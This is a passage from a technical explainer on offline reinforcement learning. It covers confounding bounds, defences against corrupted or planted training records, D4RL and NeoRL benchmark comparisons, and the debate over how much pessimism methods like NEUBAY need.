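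In a problem with many steps, treatment also changes which states come next. Kallus and Zhou study the long-run average reward and look for w(s), the ratio of how often the new policy would visit each state to how often the demonstrator did. It must satisfy

w(k) = average of π(a | s) w(s) β over recorded transitions into k,

where β is the unknown weight from the example. The policy's value is the average of w(s) times the reward. Its interval runs from the lowest to the highest value that any permitted β can produce. Kallus and Zhou prove that this interval is sharp, meaning that the data and assumptions rule out none of the values inside it.

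Checking whether a given w is possible means solving a linear program, which computers do quickly. Finding the lowest value is much harder because w and β multiply each other. The practical algorithm uses gradient descent, so, like RAMBO, it may return a lower bound that is too high.

The result also requires that past actions do not influence the hidden information. A patient's income or attitude to risk would meet this condition, but unrecorded organ damage would violate it if an earlier drug caused the damage. Kallus and Zhou warn that without this condition, the bounds may have to be exponentially conservative. For instance, if hidden influence could shift the weights by a factor of 1.5 at each step, the weights could be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 after 20 steps.

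*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps and new hidden influences at each step. Robust Markov decision processes give higher lower bounds in these tasks because they can use knowledge about how states change. When the same hidden factor persists throughout, existing methods give extremely conservative bounds. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a formula for the sharp worst case, so a learner can choose a policy by its worst case without a separate search. Sharpness matters because a loose bound can lead to a needlessly cautious policy.

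### Records that are wrong or planted

Suppose that up to K of the n rewards in a dataset are false, and nobody knows which. If all the false ones belong to one action with N records, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, that action's average reward could be too high by as much as K/N. Subtracting both K/N and the sampling margin from that average makes the lower bound valid again.

In the two-action example, action A had 1,000 records and a lower bound of 0.66, and action B could overtake it with 16 records that all showed a reward of 1. If up to 10 of the 1,016 rewards may be false, subtracting the most they could have added to each action's average reward lowers A's bound to 0.65 and B's from 0.66 to 0.04. Pessimism about small samples already gives some protection against a few planted successes, but that protection is reliable only with this extra deduction.

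How much false records add to the learner's loss depends on coverage. If a fraction κ = K/n of the records is false and the best action makes up 1/C of the records, that action's extra deduction is κC. Its average may also be too low by κC, so by the inequality behind pessimism, false records add at most 2κC to the loss. With 1% of records false and C = 2, this bound is 0.04. Unlike the sampling error, it does not shrink as the dataset grows for a fixed κ.

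No method can avoid a loss of this order. For example, suppose two actions each have half the records, and one succeeds 52% of the time and the other 50%. An attacker who can alter 1% of all records can alter 2% of the better action's records, which is enough to make both actions appear to succeed 50% of the time. The learner cannot tell which action is better, so it loses at least 0.01 on average in at least one of the two possible cases (the first action is better, or the second is). The upper bound of 0.04 is therefore within a factor of four of the best possible in this example.

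Over many steps, a false next state can do as much harm as a false reward. Deducting K/N(s, a) from every pair is safe but deducts more than necessary, because it assumes that all K false records affect every pair at once. In a task with S states, the total deduction along a policy's path can be up to S times what K false records could justify. A minimum over all ways of distributing the K false records among the pairs would be tighter, but harder to compute because the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

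Xuezhou Zhang and coauthors proved in 2021 that for linear models with d features, a loss of order dκ is unavoidable in the worst case, even if only rewards are false. They also proved that without full coverage, no method can adapt to an unknown κ, so the learner has to know an upper limit on it. The original two-action example suggests why, since both of B's successes could be false even if κ were only 0.2%.

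A different defence certifies how much reward a finished policy will still earn if someone has tampered with its training data. COPA, which Fan Wu and coauthors published in 2022, works in this way. The learner divides the recorded episodes into groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects one group and so changes at most one vote. (Altering an episode counts as removing one and adding another.)

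Suppose that 34 of 50 policies vote for action A and 16 for B. Nine changed votes would produce a tie, so A wins even if an attacker controls eight episodes. In a later state the vote might be 27 to 23, and an attacker who controls five episodes could reverse it. To certify a minimum reward against this attacker, the learner follows both actions from that state and records the lower total. If one action leads to a total reward of 6 and the other to 2, the certified minimum is 2.

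This certificate needs no estimate of how the attacker behaves, but each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data and may be much worse than one trained on all of it. The search can also grow exponentially when many votes are close. The search treats states separately, as if the attacker could choose five new episodes in each one, so the true minimum may be higher than the certificate. The learner also needs a reliable simulator to follow the actions. A hospital that has only its records would have to learn the simulator from the same data an attacker may have tampered with.

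## Benchmark results and the case for less pessimism

Most theorems about pessimism do not cover the neural-network methods that people use in practice, so the evidence for those methods is largely benchmark scores. Recent scores also raise the question of how much pessimism a learner needs. In 2026, a method that averages over plausible models, instead of optimizing for the worst one, scored close to the best pessimistic methods on some tasks and far below them on others.

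### What the benchmarks measure

D4RL, the most common benchmark, is a public collection of datasets from simulated robots. Researchers most often use its 12 locomotion datasets, four each for a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. The "random" data come from random actions, and the "medium" data from a policy of middling skill. "Medium-replay" contains the data collected while an agent was learning to reach that level, and "medium-expert" mixes the medium policy's data with an expert's. The datasets range from about 100,000 to 2 million steps.

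NeoRL uses nearly the same robots, with nine datasets from policies of low, medium and high skill. These policies vary their actions less, so the data cover fewer alternative actions. D4RL also has harder tasks. In Adroit, a robotic arm handles a pen, a door or a hammer, and some of the data come from human demonstrators. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches its goal in a maze.

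After training, researchers run the policy in the simulator and normalise its return:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

The locomotion experts, which score 100 by definition, are not optimal, so good policies can score about 120.

The learner never tries its actions during training, but researchers usually choose its settings by running the trained policies in the simulator and seeing which performs best. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that they do this and that it is common practice. A hospital could not do the same, because it would have to try every candidate policy on patients.

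Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates performance, just as picking the action with the highest estimate exaggerates that action's value. Ni and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings on each D4RL locomotion dataset. If all 15 were equally good, and each score was an average of six runs with a standard deviation of 19.3, as in one of their results, the highest-scoring combination would look about 14 points better than it really was. Tuning can make an even larger difference. MOBILE, a pessimistic method that penalises disagreement between models about an action's value, averaged 0 on AntMaze in one paper and 28.9 in another that tuned it differently.

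### Scores on the same tasks

The table gives average scores on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets and the nine NeoRL datasets, taken from comparisons by Ni and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. It includes two newer methods not yet discussed. LEQ estimates values with a regression that gives more weight to low outcomes, and VIPO trains its transition model to predict the behaviour policy's value as well as the next state.

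| Method | Main source of caution | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies the demonstrator | 36.5 | |
| BEAR | Allows only plausible demonstrator actions | 42.2 | |
| BRAC | Penalises departures from the demonstrator | 43.1 | |
| CQL | Lowers values of unrecorded actions | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| MOReL | Ends episodes in unknown regions | 64.3 | |
| COMBO | Lowers values of simulated decisions | 66.8 | 49.0 |
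| RAMBO | Trains the model as an adversary | 68.9 | |
| MOPO | Penalises uncertain rewards | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| LEQ | Leans towards low values | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | Gives bad models more weight | 79.9 | |
| MOBILE | Penalises disagreement about values | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| NEUBAY | No penalty, averages over models | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| VIPO | Penalises inconsistent values | 83.6 | 73.3 |

The best methods score more than twice as high as cloning. But differences of a few points mean little, because most scores come from separate papers that trained for different lengths of time, from 1 to 3 million steps. MOPO's D4RL score also comes from a later, retuned version. Guo and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, while NEUBAY reached almost the same average with two settings tuned for each dataset. Averages also depend on the choice of datasets. Guo and colleagues' method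 averages about 8 points higher on the 18 datasets in its own paper, which adds expert and full-replay data.

### A high score is not a valid lower bound

Most benchmark papers report only the policy's return, which does not show whether the learner's own estimate was a lower bound. Rothfuss and colleagues checked this directly for HAMBO, and its bounds held in every run.

Guo and colleagues report both for three medium datasets. Their method uses the k-th lowest value among ten sampled models, so a smaller k is more pessimistic.

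| k | Hopper, estimate | Hopper, actual | Walker, estimate | Walker, actual | Cheetah, estimate | Cheetah, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 106.2 | 33.3 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 105.2 | 106.8 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| 3 | **106.6** | **90.8** | 82.5 | 105.1 | 70.1 | 77.3 |

The estimate is below the actual score in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the hopper with k = 3, it is about 16 points too high. A user with only the dataset could not detect this error, because the hopper's estimate rises slightly from k = 2 to k = 3 while its actual score falls. For the walker and the cheetah, k = 3 gives the highest actual scores. The walker's estimate for k = 1 is a valid lower bound, but it is 49 points too low, and the k = 1 policy has the lowest actual score of the three walker policies.

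### Whether disagreement tracks error

Many pessimistic methods assume that the networks in an ensemble disagree most where their predictions are worst. Ni and colleagues tested this by feeding recorded sequences of actions into their models and comparing the predicted states with the real ones. They used models trained on each of six datasets and tested each on three kinds of action sequence. They measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if predictions fall in the same order when ranked by either measure and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 for a cheetah model on the kind of data it had learned from, but below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 tests.

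Even a perfect rank correlation would not make disagreement a safe margin. If three predictions have errors of 1, 2 and 4 and the networks disagree by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the order is right but every margin is at least ten times too small. The tests also used recorded actions, whereas a learned policy picks actions because their estimated values are high. Guo and colleagues found that during training their policy first moved towards states where the models agreed, then slowly drifted away from them. In this second phase, when an undetected error would do the most harm, estimated values tended to rise along with disagreement.

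Ni and colleagues reply that disagreement doesn't have to rank every error correctly if the learner uses it only to decide when to stop a simulation. It only has to exceed the stopping threshold when the error is severe, and they found that it did.

### Averaging over plausible models

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is the method that Ni and colleagues built on this idea. It replaces the minimum over models with an average:

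max over π of average over P of J(π, P),

where more probable models count for more. In practice, 100 neural networks stand in for the probability distribution and all count equally. This average is never below the minimum over the same models, and it is not a lower bound on the policy's value.

The best policy for this objective may need a memory. Each simulated episode uses one network throughout, so the policy can learn to infer from early results which network is in use. After deployment, it adapts to the real environment in the same way. Its weights stay fixed, but its memory of the episode affects its next actions.

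Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed slot machine. The dataset holds 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 with probability 0.5, and none of the second. After training, the networks agree closely about the first arm, and their disagreement about the second is roughly ten times as large. A learner with a large enough penalty for disagreement always pulls the first arm. The averaging learner tries the second arm during deployment and then settles on whichever arm seems better.

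Suppose an episode has 100 pulls and the averaging learner needs ten of them to judge the second arm. If that arm pays 99% of the time, the learner earns about 99, while the pessimistic learner earns 50. If it pays 1% of the time, the averaging learner earns about 45. Ni and colleagues varied the second arm's chance of paying from 1% to 99% in their experiment and found the same pattern, with small losses when the arm was worse and large gains when it was much better.

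The example favours averaging because a bad pull loses very little reward and the episode is long enough for the learner to use what it finds out. The networks' estimates for the second arm also come from their random starting weights, since no data can correct them. A different distribution of starting weights could make the learner explore too much or not at all.

They also prove that such problems exist, with the averaging policy beating the worst-case policy by a definite margin, but the theorem does not show how common these problems are. The argument against the worst-case policy applies equally to any fixed choice between the arms based on the same data, so the advantage has to come from adapting during deployment.

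### Why NEUBAY simulates long episodes

Without a penalty, the learner needs another way to control overestimation. Ni and colleagues' answer is to rely less on estimated future values. A learner with a transition model can value a decision by simulating H steps and adding an estimate for everything afterwards:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q(s_H, a_H).

The last term is the most likely to be too high. Short simulations often stop in states whose values the learner uses but never updates, so errors in those values persist. A longer simulation discounts this term more heavily. If the term is 100 too high before discounting and γ is 0.99, the whole estimate is 95 too high after 5 steps, 37 too high after 100 and less than 1 too high after 500.

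The drawback of long simulations is that the model's errors add up, so most methods stop within 20 steps. To limit these errors, NEUBAY stops a simulation when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. MOReL would assign the lowest possible reward from that point, but NEUBAY still adds the estimated value. NEUBAY also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors grew explosively in 16 of the 18 tests of model error.

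The table shows average D4RL locomotion scores for different simulation lengths.

| Length of simulation | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14.8 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Until disagreement passes the threshold | 80.1 |

With short simulations, estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns. These results show that dropping the penalty from an existing method requires changing other parts of it too. NEUBAY's value estimates are also still somewhat conservative, because each update uses the lower estimate from two value networks picked from a group of ten. Ni and colleagues regard this as a way to stabilise training, not as pessimism.

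### Where averaging works

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion against 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method, and 64.7 on NeoRL against VIPO's 73.3. On the six Adroit datasets it scored 21.1, about the same as cloning, while the best method scored 35.2. On AntMaze it scored about 29, while LEQ scored 65. NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them.

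Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by the skill of the behaviour policy and by coverage. They counted a method among the best if its score was statistically indistinguishable from the top score.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This fits the slot-machine example, where averaging helps because the demonstrator never chose the better arm. But methods whose results vary widely can more easily pass the test for being among the best. On the hopper's random data, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5 between runs, so even a large difference from the top score could be due to chance.

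Adapting during deployment explains little of the locomotion results. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the D4RL average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. The locomotion scores are therefore better evidence for long simulations than for the argument about adapting. Removing memory mattered much more in the mazes, lowering the average from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY had scored clearly above zero.

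### Adding the penalty back

Published methods differ in many ways besides pessimism, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Ni and colleagues ran a more controlled test by adding a penalty to NEUBAY and changing nothing else. They divided the networks' disagreement by its average on the recorded data, multiplied it by λ, and subtracted the result from each simulated reward.

| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit, 3 datasets | AntMaze, 4 datasets |
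|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Small penalties barely change the average D4RL locomotion score, and large ones lower it. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty severely hurts performance, probably because it discourages the exploration in simulation that the robot needs to find its first reward.

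The D4RL average stays steady, but scores on individual datasets change a lot. With λ = 0.2, the hopper's score on medium data rises from 54.2 to 105.8, while the walker's falls from 106.4 to 77.9. Excluding the hopper's medium dataset, the average falls from 82.5 to 78.1. The best penalty strength also differs between datasets for the same robot. On the hopper's random data, it is 0.04, which raises the score from 24.5 to 48.2.

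Picking the best of the five strengths for each dataset would raise the average to 86.8, higher than VIPO's. Some of that gain would come from choosing lucky runs, but much of the hopper's improvement is probably real. Pessimism can therefore be valuable even when it has no effect on average. However, Ni and colleagues found the best strengths by running policies in the simulator, and a learner with only the records would need another way to choose.

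The test also somewhat favours λ = 0, because the other settings were tuned without a penalty. Every version stops its simulations at the disagreement threshold, so the test measures the effect of adding a penalty to that safeguard.

### Narrow human demonstrations

The pen task gives the best evidence on how these methods handle human data. Its human dataset has only 5,000 to 10,000 steps, with 45 numbers in each state and 24 in each action. Its "cloned" dataset, which mixes human demonstrations with records from a policy that imitates them, has at least 500,000 steps.

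| Method | Human data | Cloned data |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance in the data | 88.7 | 68.7 |
| ReBRAC | 103.2 | 102.8 |
| ARMOR | 72.8 | 51.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| MOPO | 10.7 | 54.6 |
| NEUBAY | 20.8 | 91.3 |
| NEUBAY with λ = 1 | 35.9 | 77.2 |

The penalty helps with the narrow human data and hurts with the larger dataset, as expected from the argument about coverage. But even with the best penalty, NEUBAY scores 35 points below plain cloning on the human data, and raising λ to 5 does not help. A few thousand steps are probably too few to learn how a pen moves in a robotic hand, and a penalty adds no information about that motion.

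Keeping the policy close to the demonstrators worked better here. ReBRAC, which penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, was the only one of 11 methods to outperform the human data. ARMOR, which judges a policy relative to a reference, roughly matched cloning. MOPO is also pessimistic, but its penalty depends on the model's apparent uncertainty, and it did worse than NEUBAY. So for small sets of human demonstrations, the form of pessimism may matter more than its strength. These results come from only one task. The human data average 7.7 on the door task and 1.5 on the hammer task, and no method scored above 12 on either, so those tasks are of little use for comparing the approaches.

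### Between the average and the worst case

A learner can also take an average that gives more weight to bad models. Guo and colleagues prove that their rule of drawing N models and using the k-th lowest value does exactly this. They call the reweighted distribution a pessimism-modulated dynamics belief. If a share F of the models give a lower value than a certain model does, the rule multiplies that model's probability by an amount proportional to

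F^(k−1) (1 − F)^(N−k).

With the paper's settings of N = 10 and k = 2, a model at the 11th percentile gains the most weight, rising to about 3.9 times its original probability. A model at the median keeps only 18% of its original probability. The very worst models also lose weight, so a single absurd prediction has little influence. With k = 1, the worst model gains the most, and its probability rises tenfold. The weights depend on the policy, because a model that is bad for one policy may be good for another.

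This method replaces λ with two settings, N and k. In the earlier table, k = 2 was best for the hopper and k = 3 for the other two robots, so the user still has to choose how pessimistic to be.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the pessimism as training proceeds. Their learner moves each action a short distance in the direction that raises a lower estimate of its value. With their settings, this estimate is the smaller of the values from two networks. They shrink the distance to zero by the end of training, reasoning that a better policy needs less protection. They report that this improved two existing methods on D4RL. However, two networks are too few to give the lower estimate a stated confidence.

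If the learner can run some trials after deployment, it can wait to decide how pessimistic to be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a group of policies that range from seeking high predicted reward to avoiding uncertainty. In its experiments, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The method therefore learns during deployment which policy to use in each state. This approach requires an environment where trying the wrong policy does little harm.

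### Average performance and safety

A policy with a high average return can still carry a large risk of disaster. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 50, while an untested action either earns 0.99 at every step or ends the episode immediately with no reward. A learner that maximises the average will try the untested action if it estimates the chance of disaster at less than about 49%. A worst-case learner will choose the safe action unless it has ruled out disaster entirely. Trying the untested action may be reasonable in a simulator, where a fall only lowers the score, but few hospitals would accept the risk. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

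Average scores also hide the risk of a bad training run, which matters to anyone who trains and deploys a single policy. On the walker's medium-replay data, NEUBAY averaged 99.3 and VIPO 98.4, but the standard deviation between runs was 19.3 for NEUBAY and 0.3 for VIPO.

Adding a penalty does not certify a policy either, as the hopper's overestimate with k = 3 shows. The records also cannot certify the benefit of exploring, however large it turns out to be. In the slot-machine example, the second arm might never pay, given the data. A policy that uses ten pulls to test it can therefore guarantee an average of only about 45, while one that always pulls the first arm can guarantee almost 50.
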